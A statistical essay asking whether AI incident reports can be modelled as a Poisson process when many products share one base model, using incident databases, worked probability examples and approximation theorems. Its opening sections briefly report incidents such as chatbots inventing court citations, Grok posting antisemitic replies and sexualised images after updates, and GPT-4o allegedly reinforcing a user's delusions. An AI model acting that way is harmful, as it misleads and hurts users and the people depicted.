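# Can AI incident reports be modelled as a Poisson process when many deployments share one base model?

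## Incidents, reports, deployments and base models

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial-intelligence system causes harm or nearly causes it, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot inventing court rulings that a lawyer then files. Several organisations record these events in public databases. The counts raise statistical questions, such as how many incidents to expect next year and whether the latest rise is more than chance.

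The Poisson process is the standard model for events that occur one at a time, at random, at some average rate. Insurers, telephone engineers and accident researchers have long used it. Its central assumption is that, once the rate is known, the count in one period does not help predict the count in another. This assumption may fail for AI incidents because many products run on the same few general-purpose models. One flaw can therefore surface in many products in the same week and remain until the developer repairs it.

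Incident reports are hard to model partly because they can cluster for different reasons. Several products may fail at once from one cause. Failures may also stay linked over months, because a flaw persists or because one incident makes the next more likely. Journalists and database editors can also create a cluster of reports, even when the failures are not clustered, by searching for more incidents like those they have just found.

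### One model, many products

A base model, often called a "foundation model" in the literature, is a general-purpose model on which developers build many products. A deployment is one product or service that runs on a base model.

GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI, shows how many deployments can share one base model. OpenAI trained the model and keeps it on servers rather than giving outside developers a copy. For a fee, their software can send text through an application programming interface to OpenAI, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and receive a reply. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic body in Paris, uses GPT-4o in its monitor of AI incidents in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, first discards events that look irrelevant, and GPT-4o then decides which of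 the rest are incidents. OpenAI's own chat product, ChatGPT, also ran on GPT-4o. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions in March 2025. A clinic's note-taking tool or a shop's customer assistant could use the same model, though these products are otherwise unrelated.

Developers change their models while customers are using them, and an update can take effect quickly. A model version is a base model as it stands between one update and the next. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a system update in July 2025 that relaxed the safety filters of Grok, the chatbot xAI had embedded in the social network X. Shortly afterwards, users were sharing Grok's antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, and xAI temporarily suspended the chatbot's text responses.

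A change to one chatbot's filters may not affect other products on the same model, but a change to the model itself reaches all of them, except where a customer has stayed on an older version, as some developers allow. Two deployments with the same base model may therefore run different versions, and a flaw introduced by an update will then be present in only one of them.

### Faults, incidents, reports and people

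One can count the faults in a model, the incidents they lead to, the reports of those incidents, or the people harmed. These counts can differ by a factor of thousands.

A fault is a defect or pattern of behaviour in a model that can produce failures, such as a tendency to invent quotations. Faults are the hardest of the four to count from outside. Between May and July 2026, the editors of the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, added entries about false citations or quotations from ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Console and the legal research tool Westlaw CoCounsel. Atherton, the database's lead editor, put 19 new entries under failures in legal filings, journalism and other formal records. Nobody can tell from a court order or a news story whether the invented citations come from one fault common to all language models or from a separate fault in each.

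An incident report is a record of an incident, such as a news article, a database entry or a regulatory filing. A single incident may have dozens of reports. The AI Incident Database consolidates several reports of the same event into one incident entry, as journalist Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Reports of one event arrive in a burst, so a stream of raw news articles would violate the Poisson assumption even if the incidents themselves met it.

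A count of incidents leaves out their size, meaning the number of people harmed. In July 2026 the automated moderation system of the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images. The database counts this as one entry, the same as a near miss that harms nobody.

Editors partly decide where these boundaries fall. After an update to Grok in late December 2025, users could make the chatbot sexualise photographs of real women and minors, and Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. An editor could treat that as one incident or as thousands. If it were counted as thousands, a single week would dominate the year's total, and no model with a steady rate and single arrivals would fit the data even roughly. The unit here is the incident as the databases record it, so the editors' rules for grouping and dating are a separate source of error.

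### The main records

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. It compares its purpose to that of accident records in aviation and road transport, which let engineers learn from other people's failures. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide what to admit. In late September 2026, the newest incident on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, so they only roughly match the totals.

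The usual source for annual counts is the AI Index, published in April 2026. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. Neither recent number is final, because editors keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series. It also cautions that the database probably undercounts incidents, most of all in regions with little media coverage.

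MIT researchers, who publish a machine-made classification of the database, report that systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share of incidents people cause on purpose grew every year from 2021 to 2025. An invented citation is a malfunction, but in a deepfake scam the generator does what the scammer wanted. A shared model can still link such scams, because the release of a better generator equips many scammers at once. The link is hard to trace, however, because according to Booth more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, and therefore an unknown base model.

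The OECD's monitor searches much more widely. A commercial news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models classify the events that concern AI. The OECD reserves the word "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so its definition of an incident is narrower than the one at the head of this section. At the end of September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards. According to Stanford HAI, the monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The monitor finds nearly as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, which gives some idea of how much a count depends on the method of collection. The monitor is itself a deployment of OpenAI's models, so if a new version classified borderline stories differently,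 the number of recorded incidents would change even if the events themselves did not.

Compulsory filings avoid some of these problems because companies must report whatever the law specifies, whether or not it is newsworthy. The longest public series of this kind for AI covers self-driving cars in California. Companies testing them had ten days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 970 reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026.

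Under California DMV rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 (*AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026), a company files a five-day report, an update and a monthly report on a collision, so one incident can now produce three filings. The rules also cover vehicles in commercial service and require companies to report the miles they drive. This allows a rate per mile. The news-based records don't allow a comparable rate, because nobody knows the total number of conversations or generated images.

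The cars in one company's robotaxi fleet run largely the same driving software, so the fleet is a fair analogue for deployments that share a base model, though a robotaxi is not itself a deployment of a general-purpose model in the sense above. Compulsory reporting is much more limited for chatbots and other general-purpose systems. Booth notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI cover only the most serious or safety-critical events.

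### Mean, variance and correlation

The mean of a set of counts is their sum divided by how many there are. The variance measures how widely the counts scatter around the mean, and is the average of their squared distances from it. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the counts.

Atherton's quarterly roundups of the AI Incident Database cover 101 new entries in the November 2025 edition, 108 in the February 2026 edition, 109 in May's and 148 in August's. The mean is 116.5, the population variance is about 340 and the standard deviation is about 18. The last quarter accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. Atherton spent part of that quarter searching Kosovo's local press for older incidents, so the higher count should not be read as a surge of harm.

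Correlation measures how closely two series move together. It is calculated by multiplying the two series' deviations from their means in each period, averaging the results, and dividing by both standard deviations. Correlation lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The hypothetical products below each average two incidents a month, with a variance of 1. Product B is uncorrelated with A, while C rises and falls exactly with A.

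| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Product B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Product C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A and B together | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A and C together | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Both pairs average four incidents a month, but the correlated pair has twice the variance. The effect grows with the number of products. If n products each have variance v and every two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is nv(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 100 products and a correlation of 0.05, the total has almost six times the variance it would have with no correlation. A correlation too weak to notice between any two products can therefore account for most of the variance in the total.

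### Why model the arrivals

A forecast of next year's incident total is of little use without a range, and the range depends on how incidents are assumed to arrive. The usual first choice is a Poisson process, because it requires only the rate, which is the expected number of incidents per unit of time. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. At least one published forecast of AI incident totals uses Poisson regression. If the rate stayed at its 2025 level of 362 a year, the standard deviation would be 19, and the total would fall between 324 and 400 in about 95% of years.

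The same property helps distinguish a real rise from chance. The count rose by 129 between 2024 and 2025. The difference between two independent Poisson counts of that size has a standard deviation of about 24, so the rise is more than five standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. If incidents came in batches of five, each caused by a single fault, the variance would be five times larger and the rise would be only about 2.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in fifty, so the count would still be good evidence of a rise, but much weaker.

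The Poisson assumption makes the largest difference to the probability of a very bad month, which is what insurers and regulators care about most. The 2025 total comes to about 30 incidents a month. If incidents arrive singly, as a Poisson process with that rate, the probability of 50 or more in a month is about one in 1,900, or roughly once in 160 years. If instead faults arrive as a Poisson process averaging six a month, and each causes five incidents at once, the average is still 30 incidents a month, but the probability of 50 or more rises to about one in twelve, or roughly once a year.

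## What a Poisson process assumes

In the simplest Poisson process, incidents arrive at a constant average rate of λ per week. The number in any period of t weeks follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the numbers in non-overlapping periods are independent. Durham University's *Poisson processes* describes the same process using the example of customers who arrive at a service point one at a time and at a constant average rate, with independent numbers in non-overlapping periods. The Poisson distribution follows from these conditions, so the description does not list it separately.

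If the expected number of incidents in a period is μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(N = k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. If the rate is 5 incidents a week, the probability of a week with none is e^(−5), or 0.7%, which is about once in three years. About 74% of weeks have between 3 and 7 incidents. The probability of a week with 15 or more is about 0.02%, or roughly once in 85 years. Two such weeks in a year would be good reason to reject the model, or at least the assumed rate.

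### Time and deployment together

A count of incidents over time doesn't show which deployment failed. A model can include this by treating each incident as a point with two coordinates, its time and its deployment. The theory doesn't require the points to lie along a line. *Poisson Point Processes* (2020), a post on the mathematics blog Almost Sure, uses the example of bombs falling on London, where each point records the place and the time.

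*Lectures on the Poisson Process* (Last and Penrose, 2017) gives the general definition, which applies to almost any kind of space. It starts from an intensity measure, a rule that assigns to each set B of points the expected number of events in it, λ(B). These expected numbers add up over disjoint sets, meaning sets with no points in common. A process is Poisson with this intensity measure if the number of events in every set B has a Poisson distribution with mean λ(B) and the numbers of events in any finite collection of disjoint sets are independent.

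Suppose three products share one base model. A clinic's note-taking tool and a shop's assistant average 2 incidents a week each, and a legal research tool averages 1. A set can be any collection of time–deployment pairs, such as the note-taking tool in the first week and the legal tool in the second. That set has 3 expected incidents, so under a Poisson process the probability that it contains none is e^(−3), or about 5%.

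On this larger space, counts must be independent across deployments as well as over time. The note-taker's count in March must be independent of its count in April, and also of the shop assistant's count in March. A shared base model most directly threatens independence across deployments, because a bad update can reach the clinic and the shop on the same afternoon.

Incident counts can be independent across deployments without being independent over time, and vice versa. If each product had its own lingering flaws, unrelated to flaws in the others, its weekly counts would depend on its counts in earlier weeks but not on the other products' counts. If faults struck at random and each broke all three products at the same moment, the products would not be independent of one another, but their weekly totals would still be independent over time.

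### The assumptions one at a time

**Independent increments.** For any finite number of non-overlapping periods, the probability of a given combination of counts is the product of the probabilities of each count. If a week without incidents has a probability of 0.7%, two such weeks in a row have a probability of 0.7% squared, or about 1 in 20,000. The condition applies to periods of every length. A flaw that lasts an hour violates it, as does one that lasts a year, though the hour-long flaw would hardly show in weekly counts.

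**Single events.** No two events happen at the same instant. Incidents can share a date without violating this assumption. If a constant-rate Poisson process produces five incidents in a week, their times are independent and uniform over the week, a property that Last and Penrose trace to William Feller. The probability that at least two of them share a calendar day is then 85%.

When an outage makes two products fail simultaneously, the Poisson assumption it violates depends on whether the record distinguishes the products. If the record contains only times, the failures are two events at one instant, which violates the assumption that events occur one at a time. If each event is recorded as a time–deployment pair, the failures are two distinct points, but they violate independence across deployments.

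A Poisson process assumes **no fixed dates**, meaning that no moment someone could name in advance has a positive probability of an incident. Suppose a developer announces that it will switch off an old model version at noon on 1 June, and the legal tool has a 30% chance of failing at that moment. Counts in separate periods can still be independent, and incidents can still occur one at a time, but the count for that week is no longer Poisson. If the rest of the week has a mean of 5, the switch-off adds 0.3 to the mean and only 0.21 to the variance, so the variance-to-mean ratio falls slightly below 1. Fixed dates matter more when counting filings than when counting incidents. For example, the monthly filings that California now requires from companies with self-driving cars tend to arrive around known dates, even though the collisions don't happen around those dates.

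### Why the counts must be Poisson

A process is Poisson if its events occur one at a time and not at fixed dates, its increments are independent, and any bounded period contains only finitely many events. According to Last and Penrose's historical notes, Erlang noticed this for telephone calls in 1909 and Bateman for alpha particles in 1910. Lévy later proved it for a constant rate, and Copeland and Regan for a varying one. Almost Sure compares the result to the central limit theorem, which explains why the normal distribution appears wherever many small independent quantities add together.

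The proof in Last and Penrose begins with periods that have no incidents. At 5 incidents a week, the probability of no incidents is 24% from Monday to Tuesday and 2.8% from Wednesday to Sunday. If the two periods are independent, the probability of no incidents all week is the product, 0.7%. The negative logarithms of the two probabilities, 1.43 and 3.57, add up to 5, the negative logarithm for the whole week. The negative logarithm of the probability of no incidents therefore adds up over disjoint periods, as an expected number of incidents must.

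We can derive the distribution of incident counts from the probabilities of having no incidents by repeated halving, a method Kingman's *Poisson Processes Revisited* uses for a closely related theorem. We divide the week into two parts with equal expected numbers of incidents, then keep dividing each part the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. With a constant rate, each is about ten minutes long and has a 0.49% chance of containing an incident. The number of pieces containing an incident is like the number of heads in 1,024 independent tosses of a heavily biased coin. As the pieces shrink, the distribution of this number approaches the Poisson distribution with mean 5.

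Both of the other assumptions are needed here. If an incident had a substantial chance of happening at a fixed date, the piece containing that date would keep that chance however small the piece became. If two incidents happened at the same instant, halving the pieces would never separate them, and the number of occupied pieces would stay below the number of incidents.

The theorem assumes less independence than the definition. When events occur one at a time and none has a fixed date, Last and Penrose require only that, for any two disjoint sets of times, whether one contains an event is independent of whether the other does. Full independence of the counts then follows.

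The rate of a Poisson process can vary over time. If it varies on a known schedule, the expected number of incidents in a period is the area under the rate curve, and the formula for the probabilities stays the same. One can build such a process from a constant-rate one by stretching time where incidents should be rare and compressing it where they should be frequent. The rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025 is therefore evidence against a constant rate, but not against a Poisson process.

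A changing rate can easily look like a failure of independence. Suppose reports arrive independently, at a rate of 3 a week for four weeks and 7 a week for the next four. The total is Poisson with mean 40. An analyst who pooled the eight weekly counts without knowing about the change would typically find overdispersion, with a mean of about 5 and a variance of about 9. A constant rate of 5 would give a variance of 5, and the extra 4 is the square of the distance between each rate and the average.

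### Independent increments without Poisson counts

Suppose, as in the earlier monthly example, that each fault causes five incidents at once, and that faults arrive at an average of one a week. The mean is again five incidents a week and the counts in different weeks are independent, but every count is now a multiple of five, and the probability of a week with no incidents is 37% instead of 0.7%. This is a compound Poisson process. Kingman mentions queues in which customers arrive in batches, and recommends treating each batch as a single point labelled with its size.

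A process with independent increments can fail to be Poisson only if it has batches or events on fixed dates. This follows from a theorem in Kingman's *Completely Random Measures* (1967) on random measures whose values on disjoint sets are independent. Applied to counts, the theorem splits any such process into events on fixed dates and batches whose arrival times form a Poisson process. So if an analyst finds no link between one week's count and the next, single incidents at a steady rate are only one possible explanation.

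### Poisson counts without independence

Weekly counts can each follow a Poisson distribution and still be dependent. For example, a product might process the same files two weeks running and then move on to new ones, so that the second week repeats the first week's failures exactly. A histogram of the weekly counts would match the Poisson distribution, but the two-week total would not. With an average of 5 incidents a week, the total would have a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, whereas a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean.

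Two Poisson counts can be dependent even if their total is also Poisson, so checking the total doesn't establish independence either. Last and Penrose include finding such a pair as an exercise. One solution starts with independent Poisson counts for two weeks, each with a mean of 1 incident, and moves six percentage points of probability between some of the combinations. Arrows in the table mark the changes, and combinations not shown keep their original probabilities.

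| Week 1 | None in week 2 | One in week 2 | Two in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 13.5% → 19.5% | 6.8% → 0.8% |
| One | 13.5% → 7.5% | 13.5% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
| Two | 6.8% → 12.8% | 6.8% → 0.8% | 3.4% |

The changes cancel in every row and column, so each week's count is still Poisson. They also cancel within each set of combinations that has the same two-week total, so the total is Poisson too. The correlation between the two counts is exactly 0, and the total's variance-to-mean ratio is exactly 1. But the first week's count helps predict the second. The expected number of incidents in week 2 is 0.84 if week 1 had none, 1.33 if it had one, and 0.67 if it had two.

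Shorter or longer periods might still give this example away. Larry Shepp and P. A. P. Moran each found processes in which the count is Poisson on every single interval, of whatever length and wherever it starts, although the increments are not independent. In the construction usually credited to Shepp, the period runs from 0 to 1 and the number of incidents comes from a Poisson distribution. Unless that number is three, the incidents fall independently and uniformly over the period, as in an ordinary Poisson process. If it is three, the probability that they fall before times x, y and z respectively is

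xyz + ε · xyz(1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)(x − y)²(y − z)²(x − z)²

where ε is a small positive number. The first term alone would give independent, uniform times, and the second ties the three times together.

The count in any single interval has exactly the distribution it would have in a Poisson process, because the second term vanishes. To find the probability that all three incidents fall between a and b, one adds and subtracts values of the formula with x, y and z each equal to either a or b. At least two of them must then be equal, so one of the squared differences is zero and the second term vanishes. To find the probability that one or two particular incidents fall between a and b, one sets the remaining letters to 1, and the second term vanishes again. The dependence appears only when one considers two intervals together, because x, y and z can then take three different values.

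Nobody would expect software to fail in this pattern, but the construction shows that even a perfect match between interval counts and the Poisson distribution, at every time scale, would not prove that the increments are independent.

### Which sets to check

Alfréd Rényi's theorem, as Kingman states it, says that a process is Poisson if the number of events in every finite union of bounded intervals has a Poisson distribution and the expected number at any single point is zero. The theorem does not assume any independence. Moran's example shows that Poisson counts in single intervals are not enough.

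Including unions matters because the probability that a union of intervals is empty depends on whether the intervals are independent. For example, at an expected 5 incidents a week, the first and third weeks of a month have 10 expected incidents together. If their combined count is Poisson, the probability of no incidents in either week is e^(−10). This equals e^(−5) times e^(−5), the product of the separate probabilities. Having no incidents in one week is therefore independent of having none in the other, and the halving argument extends this independence to the full counts.

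Last and Penrose give a version in which only the probabilities of empty sets need checking, as long as events come singly. This condition is needed because replacing every event in a Poisson process with two simultaneous events would leave the same periods quiet but make every count even. We can therefore use quiet weeks to estimate how often faults arrive, but not how many incidents each fault causes.

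Rényi's theorem also holds for pairs of time and deployment, where it suggests a practical check. The note-taker and the shop assistant, at 2 incidents a week each, both have a 13.5% chance of a quiet week, with no incidents. If they are independent, both are quiet in 1.8% of weeks. If they always failed together, both would be quiet in 13.5% of weeks. An excess of weeks in which both are quiet, or in which both fail, is therefore a sign of shared failures. A finite record can't cover every possible set, so it is sensible to check those where a shared model would do the most damage, such as several products in the days after an update.

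### What last week's count is worth to a forecaster

Independent increments make last week's count useless to a forecaster who knows the rate. If the rate is 5 a week and last week brought 15 incidents, the forecast for next week is still 5, and the probability of a week with none is still 0.7%. A lull does not make an incident overdue either. With a constant rate, the gaps between incidents are independent and exponentially distributed, and Last and Penrose prove that the process can also be defined this way. At 5 a week, the average wait is 33.6 hours whether the last incident happened a minute ago or four days ago. About 12% of gaps last more than three days.

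In 1964, Shinzo Watanabe proved a converse, that a process must be Poisson if its events occur one at a time and their rate at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, follows a schedule fixed in advance. Modelling AI incidents as a Poisson process with a known rate therefore assumes that no history of past incidents, however detailed, would improve on a forecast from the rate alone. When the process is defined over both time and deployments, that history includes incidents in other products.

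In practice forecasters rarely know the rate, so last week's count helps them predict this week's. Suppose the latest model version may contain a flaw that raises the rate from 3 incidents a week to 7, and the forecaster thinks the flaw is as likely as not. The initial forecast is then 5. After a week with nine incidents, the probability of the flaw rises to 97% and the forecast to 6.9. After a week with two, the probability falls to 9% and the forecast to 3.4.

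In this example, no incident causes another, and the weekly counts are independent given the true rate. For anyone who cannot observe the flaw, the counts are dependent because earlier weeks give evidence about which rate applies. A process that is Poisson once its random rate is known is called a Cox process. Whether incidents have independent increments can therefore depend on what the forecaster knows, and a developer who can see the AI model's test results may need a different statistical model from an outsider who sees only the incident counts.

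### Thinning, delaying and adding

Three further theorems describe what happens to a Poisson process when someone keeps only some events, delays events, or combines several processes. Each theorem has its own independence condition, which is easy to overlook because the theorems are so convenient.

If each event in a Poisson process is kept with some probability and otherwise dropped, the kept and dropped events form two independent Poisson processes, a result called the thinning theorem. If incidents average 5 a week and each has a 40% chance of injuring someone, injurious incidents average 2 a week and harmless ones 3. Even in a week with six injurious incidents, the expected number of harmless ones is still three. The probability of injury may vary with time or deployment, but given the incidents, whether one causes injury must be independent of whether the others do. If a single coin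 toss with a 40% chance of heads determined whether all of a week's incidents were injurious, the number of injurious incidents would still average 2 a week, but its variance would be 8 instead of 2.

By the displacement theorem, moving each event of a Poisson process by a random amount gives another Poisson process if the moves all come from one distribution and are independent of one another and of the original events. A constant rate stays constant, except during a start-up period if the process has a first day. A changing rate becomes smoother. For example, if delays are spread evenly over four weeks, a sudden jump from 3 to 7 incidents a week becomes a gradual rise over four weeks.

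When several events share a delay, the resulting counts may not be Poisson. Suppose all of a week's incidents either stay in that week or move together to the next, with equal probability. If incidents average 5 a week, the average does not change, but about a quarter of weeks are now empty and the variance rises from 5 to 17.5. The thinning and displacement theorems are both useful for modelling how incidents become reports, because someone must notice each incident and then take time to record it.

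By the superposition theorem, the sum of independent Poisson processes is a Poisson process, and the rates add. If independent, the clinic's, the shop's and the legal tool's incidents, at 2, 2 and 1 a week, would together form a Poisson process with a rate of 5 a week. The rates may differ and may change over time, and the theorem allows infinitely many processes. However, it is not enough for each process to be Poisson on its own, because the theorem also requires them to be independent of one another.

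Suppose faults in a shared base model arrive as a Poisson process at one a week. Each fault eventually causes one incident in the note-taker and one in the shop assistant, after separate random delays. By the displacement theorem, each product's incidents form a Poisson process, so no test on either product alone could detect a departure from the Poisson model. But each incident in one product is paired with an incident in the other, so the two processes are not independent and their sum is not a Poisson process. Total counts over windows of a few hours would look nearly Poisson, since two incidents from the same fault would seldom fall in the same window. Over periods much longer than the delays, almost every fault adds two incidents to the total, and the variance-to-mean ratio approaches 2.

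## Why independent deployments would produce a Poisson process

The best argument for the Poisson model is that the merged stream of incidents from many deployments is close to a Poisson process if the deployments fail independently and each contributes few of the incidents. This holds even if no single deployment's stream is Poisson. The superposition theorem, by contrast, applies only to streams that are already Poisson, and nobody has shown that any single AI product's incidents are. A product might fail mostly on Mondays, or run safely for months after each repair.

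### Merging many sparse streams

In a renewal process, the gaps between events are independent and all follow one distribution. By the Palm–Khintchine theorem, if many independent renewal processes have been running for a long time, their combined events approach a Poisson process as the number of processes grows. This requires that the total rate stays fixed and that each process becomes so sparse that two of its events hardly ever fall within any given fixed period.

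Suppose 1,000 deployments each have an incident exactly every 200 weeks, and their cycles began at independent random times. Each deployment's incidents are evenly spaced, so on their own they are nothing like a Poisson process. In any given week, each deployment has a 0.5% chance of an incident, and together they average five. After a week with no incidents, the forecast for the next week is 5.03, and after a week with 15, it is 4.95. The counts in neighbouring weeks are nearly independent because they come from different deployments, which are independent of each other. *Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes* (Chen and Xia, 2011) gives a bound on the error in treating merged renewal processes as a Poisson process, with telephone subscribers as the example. For one week of these deployments, the bound is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for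 both the number of incidents and their times.

The regularity reappears over longer periods. Exactly 1,000 incidents occur every 200 weeks, and the yearly count has a variance-to-mean ratio of 0.74, so the approximation is good only for periods much shorter than the usual gap between one deployment's incidents. *On Poisson Approximations for Superposition Arrival Processes in Queues* reports simulations of a single-server queue fed by up to 1,024 merged renewal processes. The average number of customers approached the Poisson prediction as the number of streams grew, but for a given number of streams, the discrepancy rose sharply as the server's load went from 50% to 90%. A busy queue clears slowly, so its length depends on arrivals over a long period. The same would be true of a safety team's backlog of incidents to investigate.

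Grigelionis (1963), in *On Convergence of Sums of Step Stochastic Processes to a Poisson Process*, dropped the assumption about gaps and found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for independent streams that are individually negligible. Huang and Su (1999), in *On the Convergence of Superpositions of Point Processes*, set out conditions of this kind one by one. For any fixed period, as the number of streams grows:

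- the largest probability that any one stream has an event must approach zero;
- the expected number of streams with two or more events must approach zero;
- the expected number of streams with exactly one event must approach a fixed value, which becomes the mean of the Poisson count.

These conditions allow a product's rate to rise after its launch and fall after a repair, in which case the limit is a Poisson process with a varying rate. However, they exclude batches, where one deployment has several incidents at once. If initial incidents average five a week across all deployments, and one in ten immediately sets off a second in the same deployment, about 0.5 deployments a week have two incidents, however many deployments there are. Huang and Su prove that such streams merge into a compound Poisson process. In this example, its variance-to-mean ratio is about 1.2.

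Bursts within a deployment matter less if only a few failures cause harm. *The law of thin processes* (Aldridge, 2026) gives a short proof that merging n independent copies of any point process, and independently keeping each event with probability 1/n, gives a result that approaches a Poisson process as n grows. Suppose a customer assistant produces wrong answers in bursts of 100, and each answer has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone. Only about one in 200 of the bursts that cause an incident will cause more than one.

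This reasoning works well for people who make their own decisions. According to *Can Customer Arrival Rates Be Modelled by Sine Waves?*, several empirical studies have found that customer arrivals at real service systems are consistent with a Poisson process whose rate varies.

### A thousand deployments in one week

A limit theorem doesn't give the error for a finite number of deployments, but an inequality of Lucien Le Cam's does. Suppose that 1,000 independent deployments each have a 0.5% chance of one incident in a week, and otherwise have none. The mean is 5. Le Cam (1960), in *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution*, compared the true probability of each possible count with its Poisson probability. If the individual chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the absolute differences add up to at most

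2(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

For the 1,000 deployments this is 2 × 1,000 × 0.005², or 0.05. The error in the probability of any one event, such as "ten or more incidents", is at most half of that, 0.025, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the overestimates and underestimates are equal in total. *Notes on the Chen-Stein method for Poisson convergence* (Gravner, 2025) includes a proof of this factor of a half.

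Le Cam's proof replaces the deployments' counts one at a time. Each count is either 0 or 1, and its replacement is a Poisson count with the same mean, 0.005. This lowers that deployment's probability of exactly one incident by about p², or 0.000025, and changes none of its other probabilities by more. Because the deployments are independent, each replacement changes the probabilities for the total by no more than it changes those for the single deployment. After 1,000 replacements, the total is exactly Poisson, and the accumulated error is at most 1,000 × 0.000025, or 0.025.

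The real error is much smaller. A sharper bound in Chen and Xia multiplies the sum of squares by (1 − e^(−λ))/λ, where λ is the mean, and gives 0.005. By direct calculation, the largest error in the probability of any event is about 0.0012. The probability of a week with no incidents, for example, is 0.665%, compared with 0.674% under the Poisson distribution.

The approximation is good because each deployment's chance of an incident is small. Having many deployments helps only by allowing a substantial total while the individual chances stay small. *A large sample property in approximating the superposition of i.i.d. point processes* (Cong, Xia and Zhang, 2019) explains that adding more sources with the same individual probability does not improve the Poisson fit. Ten deployments with a 50% chance each would also average five incidents a week, but the variance would be 2.5 and the count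 could never exceed ten, whereas the Poisson distribution gives counts above ten a probability of 1.4%.

The deployments need not be equally safe. Le Cam pointed out that a few of them can have a chance of an incident as high as one in four if they contribute little to the total. A product as widely used as ChatGPT may not meet this condition, since it could account for several recorded incidents in one week. Treating each user or conversation as a separate source avoids this problem, because any one conversation is very unlikely to cause an incident. But all those conversations run on the same model, or on a few versions of it, so this makes the argument depend more on independence, which is its weakest premise.

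### Dropping independence

The Chen–Stein method gives an error bound for events that may depend on one another. Louis Chen developed it in 1975 from Charles Stein's method for the normal distribution. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, put it into a form that is easy to apply. For each deployment i, one chooses a neighbourhood of dependence Bᵢ. This set contains the deployment itself and the others whose failures are linked to its own. If pᵢ is the probability that deployment i fails and pᵢⱼ the probability that i and j both fail, the bound depends on three sums:

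- b₁ is the sum of pᵢpⱼ over every deployment i and every j in its neighbourhood, including i itself. It measures how large the neighbourhoods are.
- b₂ is the sum of pᵢⱼ over every deployment i and every other j in its neighbourhood. It measures how often neighbours fail together.
- b₃ covers dependence that the neighbourhoods leave out. For each deployment, it takes the average amount by which the probability of failure changes when one learns what happened to every deployment outside the neighbourhood, and adds these amounts up.

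The error in the probability of any event concerning the total is then at most

(b₁ + b₂) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ + b₃ × min(1, 1.4/√λ)

Arratia and colleagues measure the error by summing the differences, so their formula is twice this one. With a mean of 5, the two multipliers are about 0.199 and 0.626.

If the 1,000 deployments are independent, each one's neighbourhood contains only itself. Then b₁ is 0.025, the other two terms are zero, and the bound is again 0.005. If all 1,000 run on one base model, any of them might fail together with any other, so each neighbourhood is the whole population. b₃ is still zero because no deployment lies outside any neighbourhood, but b₁ is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.005², or 25, and the bound is at least 4.97 whatever the value of b₂. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information.

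### A hundred base models with ten deployments each

Suppose instead that the deployments are spread evenly over 100 base models, and that deployments of different base models fail independently. Each neighbourhood now has ten members, b₁ falls to 0.25, and b₃ is still zero. Let q be the probability that one deployment fails given that another particular deployment of the same model has failed. Then b₂ is 1,000 × 9 × 0.005 × q, or 45q, so the bound depends on q.

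| Chance that a second deployment fails, given that the first did | b₂ | Bound on the error | Variance-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no link) | 0.225 | 0.09 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.94 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 4.5 (no information) | 5.45 |

The last column is exact, because b₂ − b₁ equals the variance minus the mean whenever deployments outside one another's neighbourhoods are independent. The bound can be much larger than the true error. In the first row, the deployments are independent and the true error is 0.0012, but allowing for possible links raises the bound to 0.09. The bound reaches 1, and so becomes uninformative, when q is about 10.6%.

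Predicting which deployments fail, as well as how many, is harder. Chen and Xia's bound for the whole pattern of failures is b₁ + b₂, without the multiplier of 0.199, and is below 1 only if q is less than about 1.7%.

The case for the Poisson model is also stronger when deployments are divided evenly among base models. If one base model has half of the deployments, those 500 contribute 500 × 500 × 0.005², or 6.25, to b₁. This alone makes the bound for the total exceed 1, however the other 500 are divided.

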